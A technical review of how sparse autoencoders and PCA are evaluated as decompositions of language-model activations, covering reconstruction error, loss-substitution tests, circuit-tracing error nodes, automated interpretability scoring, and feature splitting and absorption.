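$$\mathrm{FVU}_A=\frac{\frac1N\sum_n\lVert x_n-\hat x_n\rVert^2}{\frac1N\sum_n\lVert x_n-\mu\rVert^2},\qquad \mathrm{FVU}_B=\frac1N\sum_n\frac{\lVert x_n-\hat x_n\rVert^2}{\lVert x_n-\mu\rVert^2}.$$

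stefanhex considers $\mathrm{FVU}_A$ the more sensible of the two, and it is the definition that matches PCA's optimality. But massive activations can drive the formulas far apart. Take 99 ordinary tokens at a squared distance of 1 from the mean, each with a squared error of 0.3, and one token at a squared distance of 9,900 that the dictionary reconstructs perfectly. $\mathrm{FVU}_A$ is 0.003 and $\mathrm{FVU}_B$ is 0.297, so the same reconstruction explains either 99.7% of the variance or 70%.

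## How much of the model's computation does each method capture?

FVU treats an error in any direction as equally bad, but the layers that use the activation don't. They may ignore a large error in one direction and respond strongly to a small one in another. If $e=\hat x-x$ is the reconstruction error, the change in the model's loss is approximately

$$\Delta L\approx g^T e+\tfrac12\,e^T H e,$$

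where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. FVU depends only on the length of $e$, while the loss also depends on its direction. So researchers measure coverage of the computation separately, by running the model on reconstructed activations. A full PCA passes this test perfectly, because its reconstruction is the activation itself. Sparse autoencoders keep most of the model's performance in many tests, but the results vary a lot between layers, and the usual score makes the losses look smaller than they are.

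### The substitution test

The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on some text and record its loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct next token.
2. Run it again on the same text, and at one layer replace every activation with its reconstruction.
3. Let the remaining layers, with their weights unchanged, compute their predictions from the reconstructions.
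4. Record the new loss and compare it with the old one.

The rise in loss is measured in nats. A rise of 0.2 nats means the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, 82% of the probability it gave before, since $e^{-0.2}\approx 0.82$.

Many papers convert the rise into *loss recovered*, which *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) defines as

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{recon}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

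Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the original model, $L_{\text{recon}}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace it. A score of 1 means the reconstruction is as good as the original activation, 0 means it is no better than zeros, and a negative score means it is worse than zeros (*Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

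Deleting activations by setting them to zero is a harsh baseline, because later layers never received all-zero activations in training. Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 12.0 with zeros, and 3.2 with the reconstruction. Then loss recovered is $(12.0-3.2)/(12.0-3.0)=97.8\%$. But a loss of 12.0 is worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens. If the baseline instead replaced each activation with the average activation and gave a loss of 5.0, the same reconstruction would score only 90%.

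In 2024, Gao and colleagues instead estimated how much training compute a model would need to reach the loss that remains after substitution. With their dictionary of 16 million latents in place, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute. If training with a tenth of the compute raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, the reconstruction above would score 97.8% on loss recovered but only 10% on this measure. More recent evaluations often report the rise in nats, which requires neither a baseline nor an estimate of how loss depends on compute.

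### Results from recent dictionaries

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on different amounts of data. On Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens instead of 500 million lowered loss recovered only slightly, and training on 25 or 50 million made hardly any difference. Dictionaries with similar scores can still contain different latents. Only 2% of the latents trained on 5 million tokens closely matched latents from the 500-million-token run, compared with 29% of those trained on 50 million.

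Delisle and Tan measured the rise in nats for the same 64-latent dictionaries whose reconstruction errors they reported. The last column below converts the rise into the probability the model still gives the correct token, relative to the clean model:

| Model | Content variance missed | Rise in loss (nats) | Probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 11% | 0.176 | 84% |
| GPT-2 | 14% | 0.081 | 92% |
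| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 0.089 | 92% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 23% | 0.108 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 0.089 | 91% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28% | 0.238 | 79% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33% | 0.115 | 89% |

Of the nine models that Delisle and Tan tested, Pythia-70M has the dictionary that leaves the least variance unexplained, yet that dictionary does the second most damage. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the damage is only about 0.15. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that reconstruction is irrelevant, but you can't infer the damage from the FVU.

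The two measures can also move by very different amounts within one model. When Delisle and Tan handled the direction of the massive activations separately, content FVU on Pythia-6.9B fell by 1.9% and the rise in loss fell by 10.6%. They can even move in opposite directions. *ReSAE* (2026) tests a type of sparse autoencoder meant for replacing several layers at once. On Pythia-1.4B it explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level, but the model predicted better with it. With 320 active latents at each of four layers, the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the clean model. (Each layer's reconstruction came from the clean activation, so errors did not feed into the next dictionary.)

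Similarly, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 on Qwen3-1.7B hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved the loss. The model apparently uses the little variance that the extra latents add.

### How the layer affects the damage

The damage also depends on where the reconstruction is inserted. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*. FVU was about the same for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but replacing the residual stream consistently raised the loss most. This is expected, because replacing the residual stream affects everything earlier layers have written to it, while replacing an MLP output affects one contribution. On Qwen3, however, He and colleagues found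 that attention outputs did worse than the residual stream. This may be partly because the two teams took attention outputs at slightly different points, before and after the layer's final linear map.

The number of layers still to come matters too, since each can amplify the error. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ran the test at eight layers of Llama-3-8B. The clean model's loss was 5.29 bits, and a uniform guess would score 16.97. These are some of the results:

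| Layer replaced | Loss (bits) | Same top prediction as the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 1% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 15% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 50% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67% |

With the layer 4 reconstruction, the model predicts little better than guessing. These figures probably understate the dictionaries' performance, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 largest latent values on each token, whether or not the SAE was trained that way. They also averaged the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution before computing the loss, so the values aren't comparable with ordinary losses.

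Tracking the error through the network one block at a time helps explain the difference between layers. Errors made at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two blocks, while errors made at layers 24 to 30 started smaller and barely grew. The late layers therefore benefit from both better reconstructions and less amplification. GPT-2 showed much less difference between layers, so the pattern may not hold for other models and dictionaries.

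### Equal error, different information

A dictionary that can't represent everything has to put its error somewhere, and neither FVU nor L0 determines where. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this with two coordinates. One input has the activation $(1,0)$ and another has $(0,1)$. Compare two reconstructions:

| Original | Reconstruction A | Reconstruction B |
|---|---|---|
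| $(1,\,0)$ | $(1.5,\,0)$ | $(1,\,0)$ |
| $(0,\,1)$ | $(0,\,1)$ | $(0,\,1.5)$ |

A and B both have a total squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1. But A's error is entirely in the first coordinate and B's is entirely in the second, so a later layer that uses only the second coordinate would work normally with A but receive a value 50% too large with B.

Two dictionaries can have the same FVU and L0 but keep entirely different information. Suppose an activation always contains two independent quantities of equal variance, each along its own coordinate, and a dictionary can represent only one. Whichever one it keeps, the FVU is 0.5 and the L0 is 1. The reconstruction replaces the other quantity with its average, even if a later layer uses that quantity.

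Deshpande also asks which information PCA preserves when it keeps only some of its components. He considers linear read-outs, which predict some target from the activation, and refits them to each reconstruction with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. If every possible target counts equally, the leading principal directions are still the best ones to keep. But the cost of dropping a direction with variance $s$ is no longer $s$. It is

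$$\left(\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\right)^2.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the read-out loss from dropping a direction is 0.98 if its variance is 100 and 0.25 if its variance is 1. The larger direction is therefore only about four times as important for read-outs, although it is a hundred times as important by squared error. The smaller direction is the better one to keep if the targets that depend on it matter more than four times as much as the others. PCA can't take this into account, because it ranks directions by variance alone.

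Deshpande then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for GPT-2 with an additional penalty for changing the predictions of such read-outs. These SAEs distorted the read-outs 10.6% to 11.4% less than ordinary SAEs of the same sparsity, and their reconstruction error was no higher.

However, a refitted read-out can compensate for some changes that the model's own layers can't. If someone applied the same rotation to every activation, a refitted read-out would adjust and predict exactly as before, but the frozen layers would receive scrambled input. When Deshpande put the reconstructions into the frozen model, the new SAEs disturbed its predictions on ordinary text 1% to 3% less than the standard SAEs did. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on prompts where the model has to choose the right one of two names. An average over ordinary text can therefore miss damage to a particular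 ability.

### What the missing part consists of

If the error were just noise, a better substitution score would be the only thing to want from it. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of it is systematic. They fitted a linear map that takes the original activation and predicts the SAE's error on it,

$$x-\hat x \approx Ax+c,$$

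and split the error into the part the map predicts and the remainder. The map predicted about half of the error vector. A similar linear prediction of just the error's size captured more than 90% of the variation. Larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same contexts as smaller ones.

Some errors are easy to predict linearly from the activation $x$. If shrinkage makes every reconstruction 5% too short, the error is $0.05x$. If the dictionary has no latent for some feature, the error contains that feature's direction, and a linear map can often estimate from $x$ how strongly the feature is present.

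The encoder can also introduce error even when the dictionary contains the right direction. Suppose a feature's strength $z$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its latent switches on only when $z$ exceeds ½. The reconstruction is perfect when the latent is on, but the error is $z$ when it is off. Because the error rises with $z$ up to the threshold and then drops to zero, the best linear prediction from $z$ accounts for only one fifth of the error's variance.

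Engels and his co-authors proposed that the linearly unpredictable part differs in kind from the predictable part and contains fewer features that the SAE has yet to learn. In their tests, new SAEs trained on the unpredictable part did worse than SAEs trained on the predictable part. When they substituted reconstructions into the model, the unpredictable part still caused a share of the rise in loss roughly proportional to its size, so adding latents for missing features can reverse only some of that rise. Choosing the active latents by a more careful search reduced the unpredictable part very slightly, and using the output of an SAE at an earlier layer reduced it more.

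### Error nodes in circuit tracing

The part of the computation that a method leaves unexplained causes more trouble when researchers trace causes across many layers, because the errors accumulate. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw a graph for a single prompt, with separate nodes for the input tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and the error. The edges show how strongly each node affects another.

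The latents come from a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It predicts the outputs of the model's MLPs from their inputs, and a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. At each layer and token position, the researchers subtract the predicted MLP output from the real one and add the difference back as a constant, called an *error node*. They also fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values on the prompt. The graph then reproduces the model's output exactly, and the direct effects between latents are linear.

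Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can show that something outside the dictionary influenced the answer without showing where it came from. Two scores measure how much of the graph has this problem. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets 60% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 40% from another error node:

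- The *replacement score* is the share of influence that runs from the tokens to the output through latents alone. Here it is $0.8\times0.6=0.48$.
- The *completeness score* is the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The output has weight 1 and the latent has weight 0.8, so the score is $(1\times0.8+0.8\times0.6)/1.8\approx0.71$.

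The completeness score is more lenient than the replacement score because an error early in a chain counts only against the node it enters, not against every path that continues from there. Both scores measure only coverage. A graph built from an exact dense decomposition would have no error nodes and so would score 1 on both, even if nobody could interpret any of its nodes.

McDougall and colleagues built such graphs for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. On their example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder accounted for a given share of the total influence with fewer latents than separate transcoders for each layer. Both kinds improved when a linear map ran alongside the latents, since the latents then didn't have to represent the MLP's linear behavior.

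### Why activations may not reveal the model's own units

A decomposition could reconstruct every activation, pass the substitution test and still divide the activations in a way that has little to do with how the model computes. PCA and ordinary SAEs learn from the activations at one layer, which reflect the data as well as the model. Suppose a model receives pairs of numbers that always fall on a complicated curve because of how the data was collected, but it processes the two numbers independently. Its activations then contain the curve, although the model doesn't use it. A wide sparse dictionary could use hundreds of latents to represent short segments of that curve.

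A layer with two neurons shows the problem in numbers. The neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the next layer adds them to get $|x|$. The only direction it uses is $(1,1)$. If $x$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the covariance of the two neurons is

$$C=\frac{1}{48}\begin{pmatrix}5&-3\\-3&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first principal component lies along $(1,-1)$, and its coefficient is proportional to $x$. It explains 80% of the variance, but if we keep only this component, the sum of the two neurons is always ½ and the next layer receives no information about $|x|$. A sparse dictionary with one latent for positive $x$ and one for negative $x$ has an FVU of 0 and an L0 of 1. It passes the substitution test perfectly, but neither latent is $|x|$, the only quantity the model uses later.

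PCA's second component lies along $(1,1)$ only because the data are symmetric. If $x$ ranges from −1 to 2 instead, the second component turns 29° away from this direction, even though the model's weights are the same.

Larger layers may have a bigger version of the same problem. A model may need ten neurons to approximate a function but use only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of their outputs. The activations still vary in the other nine directions, and a decomposition may well produce components for them. These components could even look interpretable, since they are active when the model computes that function.

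One reply is that interpretability doesn't require the model's own units. A latent that reliably indicates a red square is useful to an analyst even if the model stores colour and shape separately, and the analyst can work out its effects on later layers afterwards. Critics answer that the raw neurons also contain everything needed to work out the model's units afterwards, and they want the decomposition itself to find those units.

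### Using gradients or decomposing the weights

If activations alone are not enough, a method can also use information about the later layers, such as gradients. In the two-neuron example, the gradient $g$ of the output with respect to the neurons is $(1,1)$ on every input. If we average $gg^T$ over the data, as PCA does with activations (but without subtracting the mean), the only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is $(1,1)$, whatever the distribution of $x$. In a real model, the gradient varies between inputs and describes only the effect of small changes to the activations, so one average may miss directions that matter for larger changes.

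Another option is to train the dictionary through the rest of the model. McDougall and colleagues did this for some of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, in a short second phase of training. The loss for this phase is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}+\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta},$$

where MSE is the squared reconstruction error and KL measures how far the substitution changes the model's predictions. The factor $\alpha$ puts the two on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets how much the predictions count. This moves error away from directions that affect the output, but it doesn't guarantee the right units. In the two-neuron example, the latents for positive and negative $x$ already give a KL of zero, so this term provides no reason to replace them with a latent for $|x|$.

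*Parameter decomposition* starts from the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^T.$$

Each piece reads the input along one direction $v_c$ and writes along one direction $u_c$. A small additional network estimates each piece's importance on a given input as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1 and requires the model's output to stay the same. Removing all or part of a piece with importance 0 must therefore leave the output unchanged, while a piece with importance 1 always stays intact. A further penalty keeps the importances low, so each input needs as few pieces as possible.

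In the two-neuron example, the next layer's weights, $(1,1)$, are already a single piece, which stays the same when the distribution of $x$ changes. Parameter decomposition also has a kind of coverage that SAEs lack, because the pieces add up to the original weights. But the explanation of a particular output uses only the important pieces, and removing the others can still change the model's predictions. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey worked with toy networks, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the method to language models.

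The approach also has drawbacks. A matrix that maps 2,304 dimensions to 9,216 has 21 million entries to decompose, while an activation on its input side has 2,304. The approach also still depends on data, since the importances come from the inputs used in training. If those inputs never use some mechanism, nothing in training favors keeping its pieces. Interpreting the pieces requires data too. A classifier's weights may show exactly how it separates two groups, but one has to look at examples to find out what the groups are.

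## How readable are the individual components?

Reconstruction and substitution tests evaluate a decomposition as a whole, and their results do not depend on whether anyone can interpret the components. Legibility tests check whether a person or a model can predict where each component is active. Latents from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually do better on these tests than principal components or neurons. But their lead depends on the layer and the test examples, and a latent with a good score can still have a misleading label.

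### Testing people on examples

In vision models, people can judge a component from the images that activate it most. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues in which participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that barely did. They then picked which of two new images they thought would also activate it strongly. The neuron's score was the percentage of participants who chose correctly.

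The experiment with human participants cost 12,000 dollars, so Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with an automatic measure of image similarity, which agreed moderately well with human choices in early layers. They scored each direction by how similar its five most activating images were to one another. In an early layer of an image classifier, k-means cluster centres scored higher than neurons, principal components and SAE latents. However, five images are a narrow basis for judging a direction. When the researchers chose test images that activated the directions less strongly, predictions became less accurate for both neurons and cluster centres.

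### Scoring a written description

For language models, the usual method is automated. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 for neurons, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, applied it to several decompositions in the same year. For each component, they did the following:

1. Run the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and record the component's coefficient on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
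2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest coefficients, show five of them to GPT-4 along with the numbers, and ask it to describe what activates the component.
3. Give only the description to a second model, GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the coefficient on every token of ten other fragments. Five of these come from the top of the range and five are random.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual coefficients. This is the component's score.

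A description can miss some of the passages where the component is active, and it can include passages where the component is inactive. *Recall* is the share of passages with the component active that the description includes, and *precision* is the share of included passages where the component is active. For a latent for court citations, the description "legal text" has high recall and low precision, while "citations of the Supreme Court" might have low recall and high precision.

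The procedure above, called *simulation*, combines both kinds of error in one correlation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed tests that need less compute and treat the description as a yes-or-no classifier. In *detection*, a language model decides whether the component is active anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the component is active on those tokens. One latent in Gemma 2 9B scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. Its description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", fits the marked word "is" but hardly narrows down which passages activate the latent.

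Paulo and colleagues scored each description on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. This even split makes precision higher than it would be in ordinary text. Suppose a latent is active in one passage in a thousand, and a scorer using its description accepts 90% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones. On the balanced test, about 95% of the accepted passages are correct. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the scorer would accept 90 of the 100 active ones and 4,995 inactive ones, so its precision would be below 2%.

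Random inactive passages are also easy to reject, because few of them resemble the active ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder examples from latents with similar directions, and cite work in which many descriptions were not specific enough to distinguish such latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that some of the latents most useful for its classification tasks had wrong descriptions.

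### Why the strongest examples flatter a component

Consider a dense component whose coefficient on each token is the sum of many small influences, which together follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. One property, A, adds 5 to the coefficient but is present on only one token in a thousand. In a million tokens, the 20 highest coefficients will almost certainly all belong to tokens with property A, and anyone who looks at them will conclude that the component stands for A. Yet A accounts for only

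$$\frac{25\times0.001\times0.999}{1+25\times0.001\times0.999}\approx 2.4\%$$

of the component's variance. On random tokens, the description "A" has a correlation of 0.16 with the coefficient. If half the tokens in the test have property A, the correlation is 0.93. A latent that is 5 on tokens with A and zero elsewhere would have a correlation of 1 in both cases.

A small sample of random text, however, often contains no strong example. Ten fragments hold 640 tokens, and there is a 53% chance that none of them has property A. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used the mixture for their main results and random fragments alone as a check. In that check, all the scores fell considerably, but the dictionary latents remained ahead, especially in early layers.

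Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from a latent's strongest examples were shorter and more specific than descriptions based on examples from its whole activation range. They were better at excluding passages where the latent was inactive, but they missed more of the passages where it was weakly active. Their median fuzzing score was 0.73, against 0.77 for the descriptions based on the whole range, which were sometimes too broad to be useful.

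### The 2023 comparison with PCA

Cunningham and colleagues compared five kinds of direction in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has six layers and 512-dimensional activations. The five were SAE latents, individual coordinates, random directions, PCA components, and components from independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of coefficients is as far from a bell curve as possible. The SAE had twice as many latents as the activations had dimensions. They scored 150 components of each kind at each layer.

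The SAE latents scored far higher than all the alternatives in the early layers. At layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. ICA was the best of the alternatives, and individual coordinates did no better than random directions. But many latents were hard to describe even in an early layer. The first five in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring one was described as "the number '5'", with some weaker activity on names.

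Dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions scored about as well on readability as larger ones. The larger ones explained more of the activation, so a wider dictionary increased coverage here without making the average latent harder to read.

The lead may shrink because later components respond to more complicated patterns, or because they are easier to understand from the tokens they make the model predict, which the test ignores. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, found that components which depend on a single token or short phrase are easier to explain from examples than those that need a wider context, and that components needing wider context become more common after the first layers. But in the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 9B, scores were lowest in the earliest layers and then stayed level, so the 2023 result may be partly specific to a very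 small model. Its ICA baseline may also have been too weak. Liu and Han say it used unoptimised code, and with their own version annotators could label 142 of 150 randomly chosen components.

### Newer comparisons

Paulo and colleagues compared SAE latents with neurons in two larger models. They also made the neurons artificially sparse, by counting only the 32 or 256 most active on each token. The median scores were as follows, where 0.5 is chance:

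| Components | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Using 32 neurons instead of 256 raised the scores by at most 0.03, so sparsity without new directions helped little. The table omits PCA because Paulo and colleagues did not test it.

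The encoder matters too. An ordinary SAE computes its coefficients in one step, and O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse combination of features, even when the activation contains enough information to do so. They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2. One had an ordinary encoder, one an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and one used an iterative search for the best coefficients on each input. They scored 500 latents from each by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

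| Encoder | Average active latents | Normalised squared error | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 36 | 0.061 | about 0.6 |
| Extra hidden layer | 31 | 0.055 | 0.83 |
| Iterative search | 19 | 0.070 | about 0.6 |

The extra layer made the latents easier to describe and slightly improved the reconstruction, so the two can improve together. It is less clear why the layer helped, since the iterative search is also a stronger encoder and its latents were no more legible than the ordinary ones, though O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained the iterative version poorly. They also based the descriptions on each latent's ten strongest examples, which favours latents whose strongest examples look consistent.

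The most recent comparison that includes PCA uses satellite data. Benson and colleagues checked how many of 20 groups of map categories, such as water or cropland, each component of AlphaEarth could distinguish. They used the AUROC, the probability that a random pixel from a category has a higher coefficient than a random pixel from outside it. They counted a component as aligned with a group if its AUROC for any category in the group was at least 0.65 or at most 0.35. The median principal component aligned with 9 groups and the median raw coordinate with 12. In one SAE, 88% of the latents aligned with at most one group.

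This sounds decisive until one sees that 80% aligned with none. For a latent that is simply on or off,

$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}}),$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the shares of pixels inside and outside the category on which it is active. To reach 0.65, the two shares must differ by 30 percentage points, but the average latent is active on only 1.6% of all pixels. Most latents therefore cannot align with a broad category, whatever they stand for, and a dictionary of random directions did as well on this count. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a similar problem for language models.

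### How reliable are the scores?

Paulo and colleagues compared the automated scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores of individual latents change a lot when researchers repeat the test with different text, different random examples or a different model writing the descriptions. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed.

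In simulation scoring on Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. With simulation or detection, the ten highest-scoring latents from one random sample of examples overlapped with the ten from another about as much as expected by chance. Rankings of individual latents by these scores are therefore unreliable, and so are small differences between types of SAE.

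Average scores are more stable. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, a much smaller difference than the gap of about 0.15 between latents and neurons in Gemma 2 9B. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes scoring latents without written descriptions, so that the score depends on the latent and not on how well a model describes it.

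### Why principal components tend to read badly

PCA mixes features even when their directions are perpendicular. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and equal variance, and their strengths have a correlation of $\rho$. The covariance matrix is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and for any $\rho$ other than zero, its principal directions are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. One component is the sum of the two features and the other is their difference. A correlation of 0.01 is enough to turn the axes by the full 45 degrees.

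If the variances are very different, the mixing almost disappears. With variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.1, the first component is only about 4 degrees away from the first feature. So a leading component can have a clear meaning when one quantity varies far more than everything else. In many language models, for example, the first principal component mostly separates tokens with massive activations from the rest. Many later components have similar variances, and small correlations between features can mix those features freely. Rare features usually end up in these later components because they contribute little variance.

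A principal component's coefficients are also hard to describe. They can be positive or negative, and the two signs may need different labels. Liu and Han labelled each side of a component separately in ICA, whose coefficients also take both signs. A principal component is also active on nearly every token, so a good description has to predict its value everywhere. In contrast, Paulo and colleagues argue that knowing whether a sparse latent is on or off is enough to capture most of its variance.

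*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) studies a transformer trained on data from IceCube, a detector made of light sensors buried in Antarctic ice. A light pulse is called "auxiliary" if no neighbouring sensor recorded a signal at about the same time, which makes it more likely to be noise. One SAE latent is active on bright events with few auxiliary pulses, and distinguishes them from dim, mostly auxiliary events with an AUROC of 0.91. Another is active on mostly auxiliary events, with an AUROC of 0.84. Both latents still distinguished their events after the researchers matched events on brightness, number of pulses and direction.

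PCA found the same structure in its tenth component, but merged clean and auxiliary activity into a single direction. This is understandable, since events with more auxiliary pulses have fewer clean ones and are usually dimmer. It may not be a fault either, because Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues describe a continuous axis of quality and brightness spread over many latents, 194 of which become less active as the auxiliary share rises and 135 more active. The auxiliary latent also passed all the checks in only one of four training runs. One signed component may be more convenient for following event quality from one extreme to the other. Benson and colleagues found something similar in AlphaEarth, where the leading latents were in effect the leading principal components split into pieces, each active in one region of the world.

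### The cost of reading every component

A full PCA of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 components, which would need 4,608 labels if the positive and negative ends of each were labeled separately. At five minutes per label, one person could write all 4,608 in 384 hours. Labeling a dictionary of 131,000 latents would take about 10,900 hours, and labeling the 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 would take one person more than 600 working years.

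So language models have to interpret most of the latents. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of detection scoring with Llama 70B at $588 per 100,000 latents, or about $94,000 for 16 million. Token-by-token simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $35 million. Finding enough examples to describe a rare latent also takes a great deal of text. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 15% of the latents in a 131,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B were never active.

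To interpret a single activation, an analyst has fewer components to look up with an SAE than with PCA, because only a few of the SAE's latents are active.

### Splitting and absorption

A wider dictionary often divides one concept among several latents, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active only on apostrophes, but not all of them, and other latents covered the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found one latent in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if the analyst finds both latents, and the finer distinction may be useful.

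*Absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-2B that appeared to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction included a small part of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

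Sparsity causes this when one feature implies another. In a toy version by Chanin and colleagues, a general feature $f_0$ is present on 25% of inputs and a specific feature $f_1$ on 5%, always together with $f_0$. The two directions are perpendicular and each feature has strength 1. Compare a dictionary that keeps them apart with one in which the specific latent has absorbed the general feature:

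| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active when both features are present | 2 | 1 |
| Average number of active latents (L0) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average sum of coefficients (L1) | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Share of $f_0$ inputs on which its latent is active | 100% | 80% |

The absorbing latent points along $f_0+f_1$ and has a coefficient of $\sqrt2$, which is less than the sum of the two coefficients of 1 that it replaces. Training therefore favours absorption under either measure of sparsity, although the general latent then misses a fifth of the inputs it should detect.

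The usual scores are unlikely to reveal the gap. Every example that activates the "starts with S" latent does start with S, so the description fits all of them. The latent's failure to activate on "short" could show up only if that word appeared among the inactive examples, and random inactive passages seldom contain it. To find such gaps, an analyst needs examples of the concept collected without using the latent.

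Chanin and colleagues did this with first letters, because the correct answer is known for every token. They trained a linear classifier on the activations and looked for tokens that it classified correctly while all the main latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction partly matched the classifier's. This test misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakened. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. No SAE's first-letter latents performed as well as the classifier. In sparser dictionaries, these latents tended to have high precision and low recall, while in denser ones they tended to have low precision and high recall.

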